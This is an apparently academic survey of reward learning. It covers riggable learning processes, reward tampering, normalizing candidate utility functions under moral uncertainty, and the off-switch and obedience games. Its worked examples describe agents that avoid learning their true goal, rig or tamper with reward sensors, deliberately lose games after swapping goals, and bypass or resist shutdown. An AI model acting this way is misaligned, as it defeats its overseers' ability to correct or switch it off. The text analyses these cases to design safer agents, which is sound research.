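Armstrong calls the missing condition "conservation of expected ethics". He illustrates it with an agent that gives even odds to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it has already worked out that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, the odds stay even and it will cause three deaths, scoring 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

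A proper Bayesian agent that could predict the answer would already have updated its probabilities, but this agent updates only once the answer is part of its history. Like the sandwich drone, it scores each future with the probabilities it would have by then, but here that gives it a reason to avoid learning the answer. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have schemed to get the answer.

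Armstrong then shows that the condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever thing is easier to make but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it remains undecided about its goal, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks, it will hear that the right goal is the harder thing, and it will score only 1. So it avoids asking, even though asking would satisfy the condition by leaving the average probability of "cake" at 0.5.

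To rule this out, the condition has to hold given any fact f:

P(U | f, a) = P(U | f)

If cakes turn out to be easy, an agent that asked would be certain that baking them is wrong. Under the stronger condition, an agent that didn't ask would be certain of this too, so it would gain nothing by not asking. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

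His alternative is to compensate the agent for changing its goal. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 by its present goal if it keeps it, and 3 by the new goal if it switches. A one-off bonus of 7 for switching makes the two options equally good, so the agent has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its goal, and it would sacrifice anything its future goal will value for a tiny gain by its present one.

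### Two parents and a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) puts these problems into a general framework. A learning process assigns a probability, P(R | h), to each reward function R after each complete history h. The agent also has a prior over environments. Each environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each action.

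A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in. In symbols, there must be a function η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

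The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent which to become, and accepts the answer. The child gets 10 if it ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if it ends up with the doctor's. The learning process is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
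|---|---|---|---|
| the parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

In the first row, the right career is a fact about the world that either parent can reveal, while in the last row, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

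No function η can produce the middle row, even though the odds there are the same with either parent. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it is certain that banking is right. It may well be in this world, so η must make banking right here. But if it asks its father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires η to make medicine right here. Since η can't give both answers, the child's goal must depend partly on whom it asks.

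Riggable processes can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. In the last row, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet both reward functions favour asking the father, which would score 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor one. Armstrong and colleagues proved that unriggable processes never lead an optimal agent into this kind of certain loss. Every riggable process would lead one into such a loss under some reassignment of its reward functions.

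### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two goals without swapping the sides. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange, so it makes the swap and loses on purpose.

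This case fails Armstrong's stronger condition. Given that the coin lands heads, the agent's action completely determines which side it wants to win.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. An agent's optimal behaviour would therefore be the same under either process.

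The theorem may sound like a reason to settle for unriggable processes, but it applies to the chess player too. To treat that agent as learning a fixed fact, the larger set has to include worlds in which the coin would land one way if the agent swapped its goals and the other way if it didn't. The reward functions can also be strange. For the child in the middle row, the uninfluenceable version uses

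1.5 × R_banker − 0.5 × R_doctor

in the world where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two careers where they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely and their average is exactly R_banker, as the theorem requires. But no parent had in mind a goal that subtracts points for success as a doctor.

### Writing the function from worlds to goals

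The remedy is to make the objective depend on the environment instead of the history, with a function η that matches what people want. Assistance games have this structure, because θ is drawn at random before play begins and the robot can't change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach direct learning and uses causal diagrams to work out what incentives such an agent has to influence the data people give it. If the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, carry information only about the objective, and don't enter into the rewards, the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative.

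That is a large improvement on an agent that picks the answer it prefers. The agent could still do harm, because interrogating someone forcefully might also be informative.

The designer has to supply η, or an equivalent link. Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent can't learn the likelihood from its own data because it never observes the true objective, so it has nothing to check the likelihood against. They add that the usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, describes people acting freely and doesn't cover data that the agent has tampered with.

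Under η, the right career for the child might be whatever the mother would answer if asked. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a designer would then have to define "asking" and "parent". If playing a recording of the mother's voice counted as asking her, the child could choose its career by choosing the recording. They also think any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle these definitions in advance.

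### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the reward function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging it, because a forgery is not evidence of what the person would have written.

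In general, the designer picks a default policy, π, and defines the objective by what the original process would have produced under it:

η(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

The experiment used a small grid containing a father, a mother, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Taking the money was worth 10 to a banker, taking the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it reached. If it asked neither, it treated the two careers as equally likely. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so for that agent the right career was whatever she would say.

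| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent learns to do | Its true reward | What the counterfactual agent learns to do | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
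| independent answers | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | asks the mother | 5.0 |
| the parents agree | asks the father | 5.2 | asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes moves on a question whose answer it could already predict, because only the mother's actual reply would make it a banker. In the second row, it avoids asking either parent, much as the earlier agent avoided hearing "cake". Until it asks, the money seems to be worth half of 10, but either parent's answer would leave it with a goal worth less than 1.

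The method protects whatever standard the designers choose, so the third row depends on their decision that the mother is right. If the default policy had led to the father, the standard agent would have earned the full 5.2.

Everitt and colleagues see one clear advantage in the counterfactual method. If the way people form and report their wishes follows stable causal rules, the agent can learn those rules and predict the counterfactual answer, so the designer doesn't have to write a likelihood. The designer still has to choose the default policy and the original learning process.

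Another drawback is that the agent may ignore real instructions that people wouldn't have given under the default policy. Suppose an agent plans to build a road, and the villagers object when they see the plans. If the default is that nobody turns the agent on, there would have been no plans for them to object to. The agent then has no reason to treat the objection as relevant, unless it can infer from the villagers' other wishes that they would dislike the road.

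### Comparing two predictions of the same reward

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep rewards as evidence about the goal while removing the agent's motive to forge them. In their model, a person sees the state of the world, s, and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility, u(s). The agent doesn't know u and can tamper with the sensor that receives the reward.

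Treating the reward as evidence doesn't help if the agent assumes that the reward sensor is accurate, because it then makes exactly the same choices as an agent that maximizes reward. When it receives reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate utility function that doesn't assign r to s. The expected utility of s is therefore also r.

Everitt and Hutter noticed that the agent has two ways to predict a reward. Its world model gives B(r | s), the probability that the sensor will show r, including any effects of tampering. Its prior over utility functions, C(u), gives C(r | s), the probability that an honest sensor would show r. They allow the agent to take an action only if

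B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. Under this constraint, the expected posterior of each candidate equals its prior:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(u) · C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives, but it can't plan to push its beliefs in a chosen direction.

One example is a chess program that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. Without the constraint, its best plan is to lose on purpose and fix the sensor at 1. That reading would convince the program that losing is good, so the plan has an expected utility of 1.

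With the constraint, the program can't rig the sensor, because a rigged sensor would always show 1, while an unaltered one would show 1 only a third of the time. Losing with an unaltered sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

The designer doesn't have to list the forms of tampering, since the agent only compares two probabilities. But the designer must ensure that B and C agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensor is certain to be intact and deriving a matching C from B. In a simulation with ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward maximizer always set its sensor to the highest value, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

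The constraint has other costs:

- The designer still has to choose the candidate utility functions, and to know of some states where nobody has tampered with the sensor.
- The equality is exact. If B and C differ slightly for every action, the agent isn't allowed to do anything. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well an approximate version would work.
- Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

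Extending the proof to many steps may be hard, because the constraint doesn't always prevent the reversal in the coin-toss example. If the program gave even odds to its two utility functions, then after a loss, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would show each value half the time, just as an unaltered sensor would. The program could therefore install the swap and learn the opposite of the truth. With only one action, it would gain nothing from this, but an agent with actions left to take might prefer the easier goal. In the simulation, the swapped sensor usually failed the test only because the prior favored one utility function.

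### A verdict that the agent cannot touch

All these remedies assume that the agent is clearly separate from the facts that determine its goal. In Demski's example of an AI whose goal is the verdict of an idealized society, the two at first seem clearly separate, because the society is imaginary and the AI can't bribe its members or forge their verdict. A causal diagram would have no arrow from the AI's actions to its objective.

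The weak point was that the society might simulate an exact copy of the AI. An AI that considers only what its actions cause will treat the copy's behaviour as fixed, so it can influence the verdict only if it reasons that the copy will make the same decision as itself.

The framework of Armstrong and colleagues cannot represent this kind of influence, because it assumes that the environment is independent of the agent's policy. An environment that contains a copy of the agent violates this assumption, since the copy follows the same policy. The envelope could have the same problem if, in the imagined hour when nobody turned the agent on, the person would have simulated the agent to help decide what to write.

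## Putting candidate utility functions on a common scale

An agent can't average candidate utility functions until somebody decides how large the numbers in each one should be. This is true even if the agent can't influence the evidence about its goal and gives each candidate exactly the right probability.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in U₁ and 0.3 in U₂, and has two options. U₁ assigns 1 to the first option and 0 to the second, and U₂ does the reverse. Weighted by credence, the first option averages 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the agent chooses the first. Multiplying every value in U₂ by ten would not change the choices of an agent with U₂ as its only goal, but it would raise the second option's average to 3, and the uncertain agent would choose the second option instead.

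In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss this problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. A utility function represents a ranking of options and gambles, and if U represents a ranking, so does kU + c for any positive k and any c. The ranking determines whether the step from tea to coffee is twice as large as the step from water to tea, but not the unit in which those steps are measured.

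With a k and a c for each candidate, the average becomes

Σᵢ pᵢ · (kᵢ · Uᵢ(x) + cᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · kᵢ · Uᵢ(x) + Σᵢ pᵢ · cᵢ

The last sum is the same for every option x, so adding a constant to a candidate doesn't change the agent's choice. (This assumes that the agent can't affect its credences. If the learning process is riggable, adding 100 to every value in U₂ gives the agent a reason to make U₂ more probable.) But the scale kᵢ multiplies the credence pᵢ, so multiplying U₂ by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its odds by ten. Evidence can correct a bad prior but not a bad scale, because a rational person who wants what U₂ describes would behave identically if the numbers were ten times larger.

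### Where the designs set the scale

Dewey's rule adds up the candidates' scores, so the units in which a programmer writes each function act as extra weights. The office assistant's two candidates each gave 1 to the preferred drink and 0 to the other, which implicitly assumes that a coffee drinker gains as much from getting the right drink as a tea drinker does. Hibbard's average of ratings from 0 to 1 similarly gives everyone's scale the same endpoints.

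In an assistance game, the scale is part of the formula for the reward. In the office-supplies game, a paperclip was worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A robot acting without evidence would value both at 0.5 on average and make 50 of each. If the designer divided all the rewards by 1 − θ, a staple would always be worth 1 and a paperclip would be worth θ/(1 − θ). For every θ except 1, the person would still rank all outcomes as before. But the average of θ/(1 − θ) between 0 and 1 is infinite, so the robot would make 90 paperclips. If the designer divided by θ instead, the robot would make 90 staples.

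In a noisy-choice model, choices reveal only the product of β and reward, so the assumed β sets the scale of the reward. Suppose Ana picks coffee over tea 95% of the time, Ben picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, and a machine can make only one pot for both. If it assumes β = 1 for each of them, it infers that the difference is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and makes coffee. If Ana's β is really 3, the difference is worth 1 to each of them and the machine should be indifferent. Using the same β for everyone therefore assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. Preferences alone can't support that assumption. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that preferences give no meaning to the statement that coffee over tea matters twice as much to Alice as beer over vodka does to Bob.

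### Four rules and three drinks

Philosophers have proposed several general rules for combining candidates whose scales are arbitrary. Suppose the office assistant has to bring one drink to a visitor, and has three candidates for what the visitor wants:

| Candidate | Credence | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.40 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| U₂ | 0.36 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| U₃ | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

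The assistant could use any of these rules:

- Follow the likeliest candidate and ignore the others.
- Range normalization: maximize Σᵢ pᵢ · Uᵢ(x) / (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ), which makes the gap between best and worst the same for every candidate.
- Variance normalization: maximize Σᵢ pᵢ · Uᵢ(x) / σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the candidate's values across the options.
- The Borda rule: maximize Σᵢ pᵢ · (number of options that Uᵢ ranks below x − number it ranks above x).

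| Rule | Coffee | Tea | Water | The assistant brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likeliest candidate | 10 | 1 | 0 | coffee |
| range | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.384 | coffee |
| variance | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.913 | water |
| Borda | −0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 | tea |

An assistant that follows the most likely candidate utility function doesn't need to compare the candidates' scales. But here it brings coffee despite a 60% chance that coffee is the visitor's least favourite drink.

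The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended range normalization by analogy with elections, in which each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. Range normalization also limits each candidate's influence, since a candidate with credence p can never change the average by more than p. But it depends only on each candidate's highest and lowest values. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer. She is nearly certain of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved. She also has a tiny credence in an absolutist view on which any lie is as bad as an action can be. If the two ranges are equal, one lie counts for as much as the distance between the utilitarian extremes, and saving her family counts for less than a billionth of that. Sophie should then tell the truth even if her credence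 in the absolutist view is one in a hundred million.

Variance normalization handles this case better, because a candidate that puts every option at the top or the bottom has a large variance for its range, and the rule scales its values down. The argument for the rule starts from a candidate that values all options equally and so has no influence on any choice. If we plot each candidate as a point, with its value for each option as a coordinate, its distance from the nearest indifferent candidate is proportional to its standard deviation. Equal standard deviations therefore give candidates with the same credence what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call "equal say".

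However, the result depends on how one counts the options. If the assistant could bring coffee or either of two identical glasses of water, the scores would change to 0.951 for coffee and 0.881 for water, so it would bring coffee. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a weight, so that the two glasses together weigh as much as a single glass would. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls these weights ad hoc. The designer would also have to supply them.

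The Borda rule needs only each candidate's ranking of the options, and it favours compromises such as tea, which comes first or second under all three candidates. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it when the candidates have nothing but an order. They reject it otherwise, because it discards information about how far apart the options are. For example, U₁ puts tea barely above water, but the Borda rule treats tea as halfway between water and coffee.

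The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects to equal say because theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. The objection seems even stronger for the assistant, because its candidates are three guesses about one visitor, who gains nothing from fairness among them. MacAskill and colleagues accept Sepielli's point where there is a fact about how two scales compare, and apply equal say only where there is no such fact.

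### Plans that every candidate ranks lower

Gustafsson's main argument counts against all four rules if the agent reapplies them at each decision. In a simple version, an agent has credence 0.5 in each of two candidates and is about to receive evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a compromise, worth 4 under both candidates, and a partisan option, worth 5 under the more likely candidate and 1 under the other.

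With only two options and two candidates, each of the four rules simply sides with the likelier candidate. Range normalization, for example, turns a gain of 1 and a loss of 3 into a gain and a loss of the same size. The agent will therefore take the partisan option whatever the evidence shows. But if U₁ is correct, the evidence will favour it with probability 0.6, so U₁ values this plan at

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

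and values always taking the compromise at 4. The figures for U₂ are the same. Both candidates rank the agent's plan below another plan that it could have followed, and establishing this requires no comparison between their scales.

An agent that averaged the numbers without rescaling them would take the compromise. More generally, an agent with fixed scales maximizes the same function at every decision, so it never chooses a plan that every candidate ranks below the same available alternative. The four rules fail because they rescale the candidates relative to one another at each decision.

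The agent could instead normalize once, over all the plans available at the start. In this example, range normalization would then select the compromise. Gustafsson rejects this solution because it makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available, and because he sees no reason to give one moment in a person's life special authority. The second reason is weaker for a machine, because its designer has to write the candidate utility functions before switching it on and can fix their scales at the same time.

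MacAskill and Ord, writing with Cotton-Barratt, favour normalizing over all the situations an agent might face, partly because normalizing separately within each situation can lead the agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In *Moral Uncertainty*, however, they and Bykvist tentatively favour normalizing within each situation, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option.

### Candidates that share a yardstick

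Sometimes the content of two candidates suggests how to compare them. MacAskill and colleagues describe one form of utilitarianism that counts only humans and another that also counts animals:

| Outcome | Humans only | Humans and animals |
|---|---|---|
| nobody exists | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

Someone who comes to believe that animals matter should conclude that more is at stake than they thought. But range normalization would divide the last column by five, which would reduce the value assigned to humans just because animals now matter too. A designer who builds candidates by adding terms to a shared formula can avoid this by not rescaling the shared terms.

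Agreement between candidates doesn't always produce a scale, though. Compare a utilitarian, who adds up the years people live, with someone who gives priority to shorter lives by adding up the square roots of each person's years. Both agree that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one, so we might set the exchange rate by the value of saving one. If that person is 16 and would live nine more years, the utilitarian counts a gain of 9 and the other view counts √25 − √16 = 1, which gives a rate of 9 to 1. If the person is 64 and would also live nine more years, the other view counts √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. The rate is then about 16.5 to 1, so no single rate fits both cases, even though the candidates agree in each.

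### A candidate with enormous stakes

An improbable candidate utility function can determine nearly everything the agent does, even on a scale that looks natural. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example from Brian Hedden, in which an agent can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. Suppose average happiness starts at 1, and the agent is unsure whether to maximize average or total happiness. The average falls by 0.5, while the total rises by 24 × 0.5 − 6 × 1 = 6 billion. If the agent gives one unit of average happiness the same weight as one unit of total happiness, it will go ahead unless its credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion.

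The scaling of candidate utility functions matters more as an agent becomes more capable. A candidate that values total happiness would hardly affect the decisions of an assistant that can only bring drinks, but it could dominate those of an agent that can change the size of the population.

Infinite stakes make the problem worse, because if a candidate treats a lie as infinitely bad, any nonzero credence in that candidate outweighs every finite consideration. If the agent also has some credence in a candidate that treats the same lie as infinitely good, its expected utility is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for example when someone gives a small probability to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the two problems to have the same solution, but they don't think anyone has found a wholly satisfactory one.

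Normalization would limit the total view's influence in Hedden's example. However, Sophie's case shows that range normalization can also cause domination by inflating a view with only two levels of value. Range normalization doesn't work for the total view over all conceivable options, because a larger total is always possible.

### Rules that do not average

The agent could instead find each option's lowest value under any candidate and choose the option for which that value is highest. For the visitor, this worst-case rule selects tea, which is worth at least 1 under every candidate, while coffee and water are each worth 0 under at least one. But the rule ignores credences, and adding a constant to a candidate can now change the choice, as rescaling it can. If we subtract 5 from every value in U₁, the worst cases become 0 for coffee, −4 for tea and −5 for water, so the assistant brings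 coffee.

Bargaining removes both kinds of arbitrariness. In a weighted version of John Nash's solution, the agent maximizes

Πᵢ (Uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

among options that are no worse than a fallback under any candidate, where dᵢ is the fallback's value under Uᵢ. Multiplying a candidate by ten multiplies this product by the same amount for every option, and a shift cancels in the subtraction. The designer has to choose the fallback, however, and it can decide the outcome. If the fallback is no drink, worth 0 to everyone, the assistant brings tea, because only tea improves on nothing under all three candidates. If the fallback is coffee, nothing else is acceptable under U₁, so the assistant brings coffee.

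Nick Bostrom has suggested a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. U₁'s delegates might give up coffee in return for the visitor's favourite lunch. Trades like this only require comparing outcomes within each candidate utility function, but someone has to choose the rules for negotiating and voting.

Arrow's theorem shows that, unless one voter dictates the result, a deterministic voting rule that uses only rankings can't both respect unanimous preferences and make the choice between two options independent of the other options. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, conclude that a designer has to decide which condition to break; the Borda rule, for example, violates independence.

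Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, are willing to give up unanimity. They argue that systems that infer reward functions from different people's moral judgements and then combine them should use weights that depend on the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a stock of insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in a view on which an agent follows simple moral rules where there are any and otherwise calculates consequences.

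The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so it multiplies the weight of any evaluation that depends on such predictions by 0.1. It then rescales the weights for each room so that they sum to one. Both views need predictions to evaluate saving the insulin, so rescaling returns their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The second view can evaluate saving the patient with a simple rule about saving lives, so the robot doesn't reduce its weight before rescaling.

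| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| value under act utilitarianism (weight) | 1 (0.60) | 0 (0.13) |
| value under the rule-based view (weight) | 4 (0.40) | 3 (0.87) |
| weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both views favour saving the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to the departments hardest to enter.

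However, the robot's decision depends on where each candidate's zero point is set, which is arbitrary. Because the weights differ between the two rooms, adding a constant to one candidate's values no longer changes both averages equally. If we add 1 to both of act utilitarianism's values, the averages become 2.8 for the insulin and 2.74 for the patient, and the robot saves the insulin. The robot could instead account for its poor predictions by keeping the original credences and lowering the insulin's expected value under each view that relies on those predictions. It would then save the patient only if at least one view favoured doing so.

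## Whether uncertainty about the objective makes an agent accept correction

A designer who gets the candidates, the link or the scales wrong will want to switch the agent off and repair it. An agent with a fixed utility function usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can achieve very little once it is off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He and his colleagues hoped that an agent unsure of its objective would let people switch it off, since it could treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

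### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a small assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, including disabling the switch.

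The philosopher Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example of Russell's. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will refuse whenever U is negative, which has a probability of 0.4. Otherwise she will accept, and the booking will be worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth

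0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The extra 8 is the loss that Alice avoids by refusing hotels she would dislike, 0.4 × 20.

In general, if the human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good. This requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the robot expected to be switched off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

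This theorem assumes that the human decides correctly, that the robot has the right model of the human and the reward, and that the robot can ask the human without reducing utility. The game also ends after one decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about U.

### When people answer wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's decision would be poor evidence of whether the car was doing it.

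They derived a formula for this trade-off. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and π(U) is the probability that the human lets it act. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is

Δ = s² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′ is the slope of π, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's own best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections had nothing to do with U. With the toddler, s² and the slope are both small, so Δ is negative.

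Neth shows that a confident robot needs very reliable answers. Suppose U is instead equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, and Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The same calculation for other ranges gives:

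| Range of U | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if Alice never errs | Error rate above which Rob shouldn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

In this example, Alice errs equally often whatever is at stake. If she erred mostly on unimportant choices, her mistakes would do less damage, but Rob would still not ask her if he were confident enough.

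If Rob is right to be so confident, booking without asking is good for Alice. But his confidence comes from his prior. Neth points out that the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed that the robot would defer even without a correct reward function. Once people can give misleading answers, the robot's deference depends on its prior, which is presumably as hard to get right as the reward function.

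Neth also separates deferring from learning. If Alice errs 2% of the time in the middle row of the table, Rob has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, as long as he can ignore it. If she refused, he would still think there was about a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel. Since he expects her to gain 45 in that case and lose only 5 otherwise, he would book it anyway.

Even a robot that could get perfectly reliable answers might refuse them if it used a decision rule other than maximizing expected utility. The proof works like the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information. That theorem assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes refuses information because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally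 intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent might assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth argues that any such probability leads the agent to refuse free information in some situation, but this doesn't establish how common those situations would be.

Designers could try to get the robot to defer by making it less sure of U than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the robot's usefulness, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Some uncertainty is still needed. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot that knows U will let a person decide only if that person is perfectly rational, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns from the human's signals. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance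 between a robot that stops deferring and one that asks too often to be much help.

### Obeying orders

The same tension appears when a person gives a robot a series of orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If the person sometimes errs and the second robot's model is right, it does better than the obedient one, but only by disobeying. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. If the person ever errs, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys.

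These results change when the robot's model has the wrong features. In simulations with ten actions per decision, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the right ones, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

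Missing features cause disobedience by leaving the robot unable to explain some orders. For example, a robot might distinguish three drinks only by sugar content and assume that people want either as much or as little sugar as possible. If someone orders the drink with the middle amount, none of the robot's candidate objectives makes that drink the best choice, so the robot brings a different one. More features would give it more ways to explain the order.

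Milli and colleagues suggest a method that errs towards obedience. The robot ignores its prior and acts on whichever objective makes the orders most probable, so it follows the first order it receives if that order is the best choice under any candidate objective. If the designer sets the rationality parameter wrongly, the robot's behaviour doesn't change, because the error only rescales the estimated reward.

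Such a robot can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders whatever it estimates, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey that order. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the test can only detect mistakes that make people's orders hard to explain.

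### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a mistake that the robot cannot discover. A person's wishes depend on a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is always worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot doesn't know θ, but the person can tell it which action to take. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ.

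The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says and whatever it believes about θ. In half of the cases with a faulty robot, or 5% of all cases, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and the other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The average is therefore at most −0.6, and the person would do better without the robot.

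Suppose the person can also tell the robot to shut down after it has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. It is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that turns θ into a reward, which is where the mistake is.

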